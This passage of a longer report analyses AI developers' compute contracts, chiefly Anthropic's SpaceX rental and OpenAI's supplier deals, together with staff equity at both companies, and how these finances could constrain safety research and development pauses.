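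SpaceX could also raise the price by threatening to end the rental. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if data centers became scarcer, SpaceX could give notice and offer the same chips at two to three times the rent. That would add $37 billion to $74 billion to Anthropic's yearly costs. Musk answered that the clause "works both ways", since SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful (Teslarati, *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*). In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that compute from its suppliers might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" (quoted by CNA).

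In a July reply on X, Musk promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is 'Clear AI Leader'*. He did not mention the price, and Anthropic probably couldn't enforce the promise.

### Musk's condition about harm to humanity

The day after Anthropic announced the deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity." According to the blog sensemaker, the condition does not appear in any known contract text. Musk did not define harm or name anyone else to judge it. Willison, whom the blog quotes, presumed Musk would decide for himself and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

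After the initial periods, SpaceX can cancel with 90 days' notice for any reason, so it doesn't need such a condition. The condition would matter if it let SpaceX take the chips back with less notice, or during the months when neither side can cancel. It is not public whether the contract allows either.

A supplier that can stop a dangerous developer has some value, because few outsiders can do this and taking away a company's chips works faster than a lawsuit. But SpaceX would gain commercially from finding its competitor at fault. Musk had called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February over what he saw as bias, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts, so his idea of harm might include behavior that Anthropic trained into its models on purpose.

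A safety plan that needs steady capacity should therefore not depend on these chips. A year-long experiment at Colossus could lose its hardware after three months, and moving software written for Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs takes engineers' time. Anthropic could avoid this by running its safety research on capacity from its firmer contracts. Its safety compute costs very roughly $700 million a year, equivalent to only 2 percent of the SpaceX rent.

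Safety research could also lose computing power indirectly, which is harder to avoid. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the Colossus capacity was for inference, which means running finished models for users, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). If SpaceX took the chips back, Anthropic would have to turn customers away or serve them with chips that it now uses for research. Managers might well then cut safety experiments along with other research, even though no safety experiments ran at Colossus.

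### Subletting unused compute

SpaceX had more compute than it could use well, as Anthropic might in a bad year. It built Colossus 1 to train Grok, then moved the training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg reporting that SpaceX had trouble linking the older site to its other data centers because of delays in passing data and mismatched chips.

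Renting out spare capacity helped SpaceX's AI business turn a profit. The business had an operating loss of about $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, it made an operating profit of $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion. About $5 billion of that revenue came from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. SpaceX had also bought the coding company Cursor and was selling more of Grok, so the improvement didn't come from rent alone.

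SpaceX owns its data centers and could rent them to anyone. Anthropic rents most of its capacity, so it would normally need its supplier's permission to sublet it. Press accounts of Anthropic's cloud contracts don't mention a right to sublet. A cloud company has reasons to refuse, because a customer reselling spare capacity cheaply could undercut the company's prices.

With permission, the result depends on the market. Suppose the hypothetical developer needs only $22 billion of its $30 billion of compute in the lean year and offers the rest to others:

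| Rent recovered on the spare $8 billion | Uncommitted remainder, $ billion |
|---|---|
| None, because nobody wants the chips | −2 |
| 40 percent of cost | 1.2 |
| Full cost | 6 |

In June SpaceX told the regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", given the shortage. That was probably true in June, but it would be much less true in a glut, when other buyers would be leaving too. Google also rents SpaceX chips, for $920 million a month, and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Together the two will be paying about $4 billion a month. If AI demand fell, SpaceX could lose both within a few months and have to find new tenants in a weak market.

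Some lenders already seem to fear this. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies whose only business is renting out AI data centers, and predicted that many of the more than 200 such companies would fail, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026). He was arguing that SpaceX is safer than they are, so he had a reason to exaggerate their problems. But if many did fail, their creditors would probably offer the chips cheaply, which would lower the rent a developer could get for its own chips.

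A developer that sublets with a short notice period also keeps most of the risk. If it owes five years of payments and its tenant can leave on 90 days' notice, it has shifted only about three months of the cost. A longer sublease would shift more, but the developer could not quickly get the chips back if it needed them for a new safety program.

Subletting would work best if one company slowed down for safety reasons while the rest of the industry kept growing, because chips would still be scarce and the company could recover much of its fixed cost. But the most likely tenants would be its competitors, who could use the chips to train their own models faster. That would defeat much of the purpose if the company had slowed down because it thought the whole field was moving too quickly. It could sublet only to hospitals, universities or other customers that don't train frontier models, though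 it would probably get less rent.

A good rental market also makes spare chips more expensive to use for research, because the developer gives up the rent they could earn. Musk has been pressing SpaceX's AI teams to justify every chip they use, because renting chips out earns more than some internal projects do, according to a New York Times report cited by Tesla Mag. SpaceX has stopped or shrunk several of those projects since September. At a developer that could sublet as easily, safety researchers would have to compete with paying tenants for chips that might otherwise sit idle.

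## OpenAI's compute deals and how they have been revised

OpenAI's compute bill is harder to estimate than Anthropic's because OpenAI is still a private company, so outsiders rely mostly on announcements, suppliers' accounts and leaked investor documents. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), a tally on a German investor site, puts OpenAI's commitments to five suppliers at more than $730 billion, over 14 times its annualized revenue of about $50 billion. OpenAI currently spends about twice what it earns.

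The totals that OpenAI gives investors have also risen and fallen by hundreds of billions of dollars within a year. Most of these changes affected OpenAI's plans without changing what it owed.

### Contracts, letters of intent and targets

A supplier can sue OpenAI for payment under a signed contract. A letter of intent sets out planned dealings but normally doesn't bind either side to pay. A spending target is a figure that OpenAI gives investors and can revise on its own.

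| Other party | Reported size | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion over about five years from 2027 | signed contract |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of Azure cloud services | signed contract |
| Amazon | $138 billion, after a $100 billion addition | signed contract |
| CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion in three deals | signed contract |
| Cerebras | more than $20 billion, through 2028 | signed contract |
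| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | signed contract |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips, no price published | term sheet |
| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts of systems, and up to $100 billion invested in OpenAI | letter of intent |

The first five rows make up the $730 billion. Many of those sums are ceilings, according to the German tally, so the firm minimum is lower by an unknown amount. CoreWeave (2025), which rents out AI chips, used "up to" for each of its three OpenAI deals. Microsoft (2025) gave a more definite figure, announcing that OpenAI "has contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services", on top of what OpenAI was already buying.

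Oracle's contract is the largest. TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion* puts the average payment at $60 billion a year, for data centers that draw 4.5 gigawatts.

Unlike the other rows, the Nvidia row shows money that Nvidia might pay to OpenAI, so the $100 billion belongs under new funding in the formula for the uncommitted remainder. Sources disagree on whether OpenAI has since made a binding commitment to Nvidia. The German tally lists AMD's as the only binding chip deal, but Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that OpenAI made binding commitments in February for capacity on Nvidia's newest chips. Both could be right if OpenAI gets that capacity through a cloud company, as it has for most of its Nvidia chips.

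### What is public about the exits

OpenAI and Oracle have not published their contract, and press reports give its size, start date and length but no cancellation terms. Microsoft's announcement gives no payment schedule, yearly minimum or exit terms. If OpenAI used only half of Oracle's capacity in 2028, it might owe the full $60 billion for that year, or much less. Outsiders can't tell whether it would owe a true-up payment, as Anthropic would under its Google and Amazon contracts.

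Under an unusual term of the Oracle deal that leaked, OpenAI and Oracle reportedly share any cost overruns and savings on the new sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. OpenAI's bill could therefore rise above $300 billion if construction costs more than planned.

More is public about OpenAI's deal with CoreWeave, which filed a redacted copy of their *Master Services Agreement* with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The agreement sets general terms, and OpenAI buys capacity through separate order forms. According to a loan document that Boardroom Alpha reproduces, CoreWeave assigned part of the agreement to an entity that borrows money, so lenders now depend on OpenAI's payments too. CoreWeave would probably need those lenders' consent to reduce OpenAI's bill.

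### The changing total

In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers in the United States. By the end of that year, OpenAI was talking about spending $1.4 trillion on infrastructure before 2030. In February 2026 it told investors the figure was about $600 billion. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*, calls the $1.4 trillion "commitments" and reports that OpenAI more than halved them.

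No supplier is reported to have released OpenAI from a contract at that point. With Amazon at its original $38 billion and Cerebras at its original $10 billion, the five signed contracts total about $620 billion. So OpenAI's target fell to roughly the amount it had already signed for, though the comparison is inexact because some of the contracts run past 2030. The $800 billion cut from the target was probably mostly plans, including much of the 26 gigawatts of chips from Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD.

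This overlap may also explain why journalists describe the same $600 billion differently. *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*, a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, describes it as spending that OpenAI was "on the hook" for, while *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a target.

In a presentation prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal, OpenAI forecast spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, an average of $171 billion a year. The forecast created no debt. It was $256 billion, or 43 percent, higher than the February figure, but Stan cautions that the earlier figure covered compute alone, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition. Additions to the Amazon and Cerebras contracts account for at most $110 billion of the increase.

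OpenAI's forecast of its cash losses over the same five years fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Spending can rise while cash losses fall because partners finance much of the construction. If Oracle borrows to build a data center, OpenAI pays nothing at first, then pays to use the building over the following years. This leaves OpenAI with more cash in 2026 but commits a larger share of its later budgets.

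Suppliers have also changed dates. In December 2025 Oracle postponed completion of some OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of labor and material shortages, according to Exame's *Oracle adia projetos para OpenAI e puxa queda das 'techs'* (2025). If OpenAI pays only for capacity Oracle has delivered, the delay also postponed some of its payments, though the reported $300 billion total didn't change.

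### Nvidia's investment, the Ohio guarantee and Stargate UK

In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it "intends to invest up to" $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installs each of ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Many headlines described this as a completed deal. Within weeks Nvidia warned in a quarterly filing that the two companies might never reach a definitive agreement. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the plan was "never a commitment", according to Asianet Newsable's *Is Nvidia's $100B Deal With OpenAI Stalled?*

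In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead of following the original $100 billion plan. Nvidia had never been obliged to invest the $100 billion, so the change did not reduce any obligation. The $30 billion was a new, firmer commitment that does not depend on how many chips OpenAI installs. Under the original plan, which worked out at $10 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would have had to install three gigawatts to receive as much. But OpenAI lost a possible $70 billion of funding for later years.

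Nvidia also scaled back its proposed guarantee for a data center in Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank in which OpenAI also holds a stake, is developing the ten-gigawatt site for OpenAI. Nvidia considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion of the financing to limit lenders' losses if OpenAI could not pay. In August it reduced the proposal to under $120 billion, which would cover only the first five gigawatts, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). The proposed guarantee per gigawatt barely changed, falling from $25 billion to a little under $24 billion. The companies will discuss financing for the rest of the site later.

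OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers and found that lenders would charge it a significant premium. Lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. As of March 2026, OpenAI owned no data centers outright, so it had none to sell in a bad year.

OpenAI also paused Stargate UK, its main infrastructure project in Britain, in April 2026. It cited energy costs and new AI regulation, according to Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*. Quinn mentions no broken contract or penalty, so OpenAI appears to have changed only a plan.

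### The rewritten Microsoft partnership

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is the only deal whose legal obligations clearly changed. The two companies have rewritten it at least three times since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

In the October 2025 version, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer it new cloud business before going elsewhere. OpenAI also promised the $250 billion of Azure purchases, which increased its future bill. Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation and received a stake of about 27 percent, worth some $135 billion.

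In April 2026 they changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced that:

- it may now sell all its products through any cloud company;
- Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive;
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue;
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap.

Exame's *OpenAI renegocia acordo com Microsoft e deve economizar US$ 97 bilhões* (2026) reports that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion. According to the article, OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and the cap limits these payments to $38 billion, while under the old terms they could have reached $135 billion. Exame dates the change to October 2025, but OpenAI's own announcement dates the cap to April 2026.

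Most of the saving depends on OpenAI growing quickly. At a 20 percent share, OpenAI reaches the cap once its revenue totals $190 billion. It forecasts revenue of $350 billion in 2030, when an uncapped share would have cost it $70 billion. But if revenue stayed at $50 billion a year from 2027, OpenAI would need almost four years to reach the cap. The payments end in 2030 anyway, so the cap would save it almost nothing in the years when it most needed money.

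OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment remained in place after the deal was revised. OpenAI's April announcement doesn't mention it, but Microsoft still reported it in its accounts for fiscal 2026, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. Microsoft also recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI for the year, and OpenAI owed it $6 billion.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*, suggests the new terms may be an attempt to shore up OpenAI's revenues. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would breach the Azure contract. According to the Financial Times, Microsoft had considered suing both companies in March. The Decoder's account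 fits the timing better, but the analyst Dan Ives has argued that an uncapped payment to Microsoft was also an obstacle to OpenAI going public.

### Why a supplier would renegotiate

A supplier that depends on one customer has a reason to keep that customer solvent. The German tally divides each OpenAI contract, at its maximum, by everything the supplier's customers have ordered and not yet received:

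| Supplier | OpenAI's possible share of the order backlog |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 45% |
| Microsoft | 37% |
| Amazon | 24% |
| CoreWeave | 17% |

Cerebras, a small chip company, may be the supplier most dependent on OpenAI, because its OpenAI contract is worth almost 40 times its 2025 revenue. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog early in 2026, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog has fallen from 57 percent in November 2025, mainly because the backlog grew.

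Oracle has the most to lose if OpenAI defaults, and it may be the least able to prevent a default by accepting lower payments. It owes about $167 billion including leases, its credit rating is one step above junk, and it would still have to pay its own lenders and landlords if OpenAI paid less or stopped paying. Microsoft and Amazon have large profits from other businesses and could afford to wait for payment.

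While compute is scarce, a supplier may also want to take capacity back from a struggling customer, because it can rent that capacity to someone else for more. Oracle announced in September 2026 that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20 percent above the original price, according to Denar's *Microsoft му врти грб на Oracle*. The same article reports that Microsoft was letting its rental from Oracle lapse, partly because the older chips no longer met its needs. EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) reports that the Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees limited near-term contract risk for the large clouds but expects that, if shortages ease, companies that only rent out compute will have more trouble.

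A supplier can ask for shares, a longer contract, more purchases or exclusive rights in return for better terms. Microsoft got most of these in October 2025, when its technology rights were extended through 2032. Amazon's February 2026 deal made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. A supplier can also give equity to its customer, as AMD did when it granted OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as deliveries reach set milestones. OpenAI had met none of these milestones by the end of September.

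A longer contract lowers the yearly bill and usually raises the total. Suppose a developer owes $60 billion a year for five years and asks to spread the payments over eight. If the supplier charges 8 percent interest, the arithmetic is:

1. Five payments of $60 billion are worth about $240 billion today at 8 percent.
2. Eight equal payments with the same value come to $41.7 billion each.
3. The developer saves $18.3 billion in each of the first five years and then pays $41.7 billion in each of three more.
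4. Its total rises from $300 billion to about $334 billion.

This would help a developer get through a lean period, but it would take money from budgets in years six to eight, when the chips would be old.

A developer that slows down for safety reasons may have a weaker case for such relief than one that is running out of money. Suppliers usually make concessions when they might otherwise not get paid, and a developer with plenty of cash can pay. The developer would have a better chance if chips were scarce and the supplier could rent them to someone else at a higher price.

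### The test of 2026

If large compute deals were easy to reduce, OpenAI should have cut its own when it ran into difficulties in 2026. It missed its goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, its yearly revenue target for ChatGPT, and several monthly revenue targets early in 2026. Mint reports that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told colleagues she was worried OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. Board members questioned chief executive Sam Altman's efforts to buy more capacity. Altman and Friar replied jointly that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can".

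Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that revenue grew by about half from the second quarter to the third, while the adjusted operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The reported margins imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion, so revenue rose by a little over $3 billion while costs rose by roughly $4 billion.

At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled. It says it is growing rapidly and that annualized revenue from corporate customers doubled in the third quarter.

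No report describes a cut to a signed cloud contract. Oracle's is still listed at $300 billion and Microsoft's at $250 billion, while those with Amazon and Cerebras have grown. The revisions affected Nvidia's intended investment and guarantee, sites that OpenAI had not yet contracted for, and OpenAI's own targets. This is awkward for OpenAI because it still owes the contracted payments, while much of the uncommitted money was due to come to it.

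But 2026 was an easy test, because the Oracle contract starts only in 2027. Its payments average $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue. The early payments are likely to be lower, since Oracle is still building and some sites have slipped to 2028. New capacity should also bring in revenue, and OpenAI argued in April that Anthropic, which bought more cautiously, had underestimated demand. Even so, the first serious test of the contract will come in 2027 and 2028.

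Investors already have doubts about OpenAI's commitments. On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, shares of Cerebras fell 17.7 percent, CoreWeave 12.2 percent, Oracle 9.4 percent, Microsoft 3.7 percent and Amazon 1.7 percent. A Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive had also unsettled AI investors, so OpenAI's news doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, the specialized suppliers lost the most, as one would expect if shareholders feared that OpenAI might pay late or ask for easier terms.

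### What funders expect in return

OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate. The July forecast implies a faster rate, with OpenAI using up $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, $233 billion of it after 2026. OpenAI would need about $100 billion more from investors or lenders even if it met its revenue forecast. If 2030 revenue fell 20 percent short of the forecast, it would be short another $70 billion in that year alone.

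Some investors have asked OpenAI to buy from them in return. Amazon plans to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI has added $100 billion to its Amazon contract, bringing the total to $138 billion. Over the life of the contract, OpenAI could pay Amazon nearly three times as much as Amazon invests. Mint reports that part of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in early 2026 also depends on specific agreements with partners. Investment tied to purchases increases the uncommitted remainder when the money arrives, but the purchases reduce it in later years.

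Other investors mainly want growth. OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Nobody can sue OpenAI merely for missing an honest forecast, but missing it would make the next funding round harder to raise. In December, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion round even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought. It plans to go public in 2027, when the Oracle payments begin.

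None of these reports connects the compute deals to OpenAI's safety spending, so any effect is an inference. Safety work probably costs too little to be the main problem, since an extra $1 billion a year would have raised the cash used in 2026 from $45 billion to $46 billion. But if Friar and her colleagues have to find savings, they may look to cut work that brings in no revenue. So far the reported cuts have been to products such as the video app Sora, while executives concentrate on coding and business customers. Security and reliability work helps sell to those customers, but long-term alignment research is harder to justify to them.

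The timing of releases is a more likely source of pressure. Suppose OpenAI held back a model for safety reasons and lost a tenth of its revenue for six months. The direct cost would be $2.5 billion, less than 6 percent of the cash it expects to use in 2026. If the delay also led investors to abandon a $20 billion round, the total cost would be nine times as high. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in 2026, so this pressure doesn't always prevent delays. Anthropic, with more than $200 billion in hand after its share sale, would have less reason to worry about investors' reaction to a delay.

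## Staff equity that vests over years at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic pay employees partly in shares, which they earn by staying for several years. These grants use little of the money the companies have not already committed, but they may have a larger effect on incentives.

### From grant to sale

A typical grant goes through five stages:

1. Grant: the company promises an employee restricted stock units (RSUs) or options. An RSU is a promise to hand over a share later. An option is a right to buy a share at a price that the company fixes at the start.
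2. Waiting period: nothing vests for the first months, often a year. An employee who leaves during this time gets nothing.
3. Vesting: the employee gains the shares or options in monthly or quarterly portions.
4. Tax: the employee owes income tax on RSUs when the shares arrive, at that day's value. Tax on options can fall due when the employee uses them to buy shares.
5. Sale: the employee sells on the stock market or, at a private company, in a sale that the company arranges.

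Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024, each giving him the right to buy a share for $1.30. A quarter vested after one year and the rest vest monthly over the next three, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The whole grant would be worth about $1.1 billion before tax at $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

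Employees of a private company may owe tax on shares before they can sell any, as Wilson explains in *AI liquidity* (2026). Anthropic avoided this problem by adding a second condition to its RSUs. Employees had to stay for the required time, usually four years in all, and wait until the registration of the public offering took effect.

### A grant worth $400,000

Suppose a company has 10 million shares worth $10 each and promises an engineer 40,000 RSUs over four years. Under American accounting rules, the company normally values the grant on the day it makes it, at $400,000, and spreads that sum over the four years. The cash cost depends on how the engineer pays the tax, here assumed to be 40 percent:

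| | Each year | Four years |
|---|---|---|
| Expense in the accounts | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| If the engineer sells shares to pay the tax: | | |
| Company's cash | almost none | almost none |
| New shares | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| If the company keeps 40% of the shares and pays the tax: | | |
| Company's cash | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| New shares | 6,000 | 24,000 |

If the engineer sells shares to pay the tax, the new shares reduce the existing owners' stake from 100 percent to 99.6 percent. The existing owners keep slightly more if the company pays the tax instead.

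If the share price doubles just after the grant, the engineer receives shares worth $800,000, but the expense stays at $100,000 a year. The company's yearly tax payment doubles to $80,000, and buying the shares back would also cost twice as much. So any cash cost of stock pay is highest when the company is doing well and falls with the share price, unlike the payments due under a minimum-spend contract.

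### Stock pay at OpenAI

OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000. According to Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, that was 34 times the typical level at 18 other large technology companies before they went public, after adjusting for inflation. OpenAI's total stock-based compensation equaled about 46 percent of its revenue, compared with 15 percent at Google and 6 percent at Facebook before their public offerings.

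OpenAI told investors that it expected this expense to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030. That would take it from about $6 billion in 2025 to $21 billion in 2030, which is 6 percent of the $350 billion in revenue OpenAI forecasts for that year. If revenue stayed at its present rate of about $50 billion a year, the share would be 42 percent.

Competition for staff explains much of the expense. Meta offered some senior researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. OpenAI responded in August 2025 with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions.

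OpenAI also ended its six-month waiting period for vesting. If a $400,000 grant vests evenly over four years, an employee who leaves after three months now keeps $25,000 of it instead of nothing. The change makes it less risky to join OpenAI and cheaper to leave soon afterwards, including for someone who objects to how the company handles safety.

### Staff costs and unvested grants at Anthropic

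Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on its roughly 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*. Stock made up $1.07 billion of this, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), leaving about $640 million for other staff costs. Over the first nine months of 2026, staff costs came to $4.8 billion, about 15 percent of revenue.

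These figures leave out the RSUs. Anthropic could not count them as an expense until its public offering was complete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. By the end of September, the unrecorded expense had reached $32.3 billion. About $8.2 billion of it falls in the quarter of the offering. The other $24.1 billion is spread over roughly two years, or about $12 billion a year, which is nearly three times the third quarter's rate of stock expense. This will lower Anthropic's reported profits from the end of 2026 without reducing its cash.

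The grants are worth far more on the market than in the accounts, which use the share value on the day of each grant. At the end of September, employees held options on 1.77 billion shares and RSUs for another 1.03 billion. At $83 a share, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* values them at $232.5 billion, an average of nearly $44 million per employee. Subtracting the average of $2.91 that employees pay to exercise each option leaves about $227 billion.

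Much of this wealth still depends on employees staying at the company. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that employees' options had $119 billion of paper gains at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. If the same proportion of option gains had vested at $83, and none of the RSUs had vested, about $140 billion of the $227 billion was still unvested at the offering.

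Other shareholders bear most of the cost of staff equity through dilution. Anthropic has about 13.2 billion shares after the offering, according to the German article *Anthropic Aktie*. If every outstanding option and RSU became a share, the owners of those 13.2 billion shares would hold 82 percent of the company. Anthropic has also set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new equity plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Issuing all of those as well would reduce the owners' stake to 70 percent. But the reserve only permits future grants, and Anthropic can leave it unused.

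Tax could turn stock pay into a substantial cash cost. The RSUs are worth about $85 billion at $83 a share. If Anthropic withheld 40 percent of the shares and paid the tax in cash, it would need $34 billion, or $8.5 billion a year over four years. That is not far below the average of $11 billion a year that it has promised Amazon. If employees sold shares to pay the tax, Anthropic would need almost none of this cash. A company that wanted to save money for safety work could therefore have employees sell shares instead, though this would cause more dilution.

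### Employee share sales

Before a company goes public, its employees depend on it to arrange sales of their shares. Wilson reports that OpenAI has completed at least eight such sales in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. In June 2026, OpenAI began planning another at a valuation of $730 billion.

Anthropic held its first share sale in 2025. It offered to buy up to 20 percent of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A second sale, in April 2026, was much larger. Current and former employees and other selected shareholders sold 180 million shares for about $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

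Such a sale costs the company nothing if outside investors buy the shares. Anthropic bought the shares itself in 2025. If it also bought all the shares in the April sale, it spent the equivalent of 3.5 percent of the cash and short-term investments it held in June.

Now that Anthropic is public, employees can sell their shares on the stock market, but not all at once. They could sell 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day, November 19, and can sell another 35 percent after Anthropic publishes its annual results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* puts the first-day limit at 316 million shares, worth $26 billion at the offering price. The remaining restrictions expire in stages during 2027.

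After those two opportunities, most employees must sell through a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 days for many employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

### Moving and hiring safety staff

Share grants do little to stop a company from moving its existing staff to safety work. A grant belongs to the employee, so an engineer who moves from training models to testing them, as some did in late 2026, keeps the same shares on the same schedule. The company doesn't have to break a contract or issue extra shares. The engineer still has to learn the new work, and the old project loses a worker.

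Hiring is more expensive because a safety researcher can usually also get a job making models more capable. UA.News' *Anthropic asks candidates about shares falling to zero* reports that Anthropic had about 50 open safety positions out of more than 600, and that its staff software engineers earn $350,000 to $850,000 a year before stock. At the company's average cost per employee, filling 50 positions would add about $64 million a year, about $24 million of it not in stock. The actual cost would be higher because the average excludes restricted stock units.

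Anthropic can easily afford the $64 million, which is less than a tenth of the roughly $700 million of compute that its safety research uses each year. High pay is a bigger problem for the nonprofits and government institutes that test models from outside. They have no shares to offer, so they must pay in cash or persuade people to work for much less.

### What employees lose in a pause

The private-share marketplace Hill estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's employees hold equity worth more than $1 million and about 2,800 hold more than $10 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. The research firm Sacra, which counts only vested equity, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million. Both firms rely on models because the filing does not list individual holdings.

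If a safety pause cut the share price by 20 percent, an engineer with $10 million of shares and RSUs would lose $2 million on paper, or between two and six years of base salary at the rates UA.News reports. A short pause might hardly change the company's finances, but the lower share price would immediately reduce its employees' wealth.

Anthropic's share price has already moved that sharply without a pause. It closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and at $82.79 on November 25, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. In less than a week, the fall reduced the value of the options and RSUs by about $40 billion, or $7.6 million for the average employee.

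Shares can also give employees a financial reason to be careful, because a disaster that ruined the company would cost them more than a pause would. But the share price reflects only harm to the company. An employee who thinks a model has a small chance of harming millions of people and a much larger chance of earning billions of dollars has a financial reason to release it.

The effect of wealth also varies from person to person. Someone who has already sold $20 million of shares can afford to resign and lose the rest, but a recent hire with a mortgage and mostly unvested RSUs has less freedom. This is a reason to let employees sell early, even though share sales make it easier for experienced people to leave.

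### The argument that staff make pauses more costly

The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* looks at what would happen inside a company that stopped training stronger models until it met some safety condition. It argues as follows:

1. The pause would take work and status away from the people who train the most capable models. Some might lose their jobs.
2. These people have influence over their colleagues and rare skills, and they can threaten to leave together. OpenAI's employees did so in 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman.
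3. Those who left would probably join companies that had not paused and would speed up their work.
4. A company that expects this has a strong reason never to pause. If it pauses anyway, it loses people to less cautious competitors.

The post is mainly about jobs and morale. A commenter adds that a pause would greatly reduce the value of shares in future profits, and that companies should pay mainly in money that keeps its value. Another commenter suggests that companies buy back the shares they have already given out.

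Vesting partly eases the worry about departures, because employees who leave give up the unvested part of their grants and a competitor has to replace it to hire them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* quotes Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, as saying that very few people have left Anthropic and that employees understand what they would lose by leaving.

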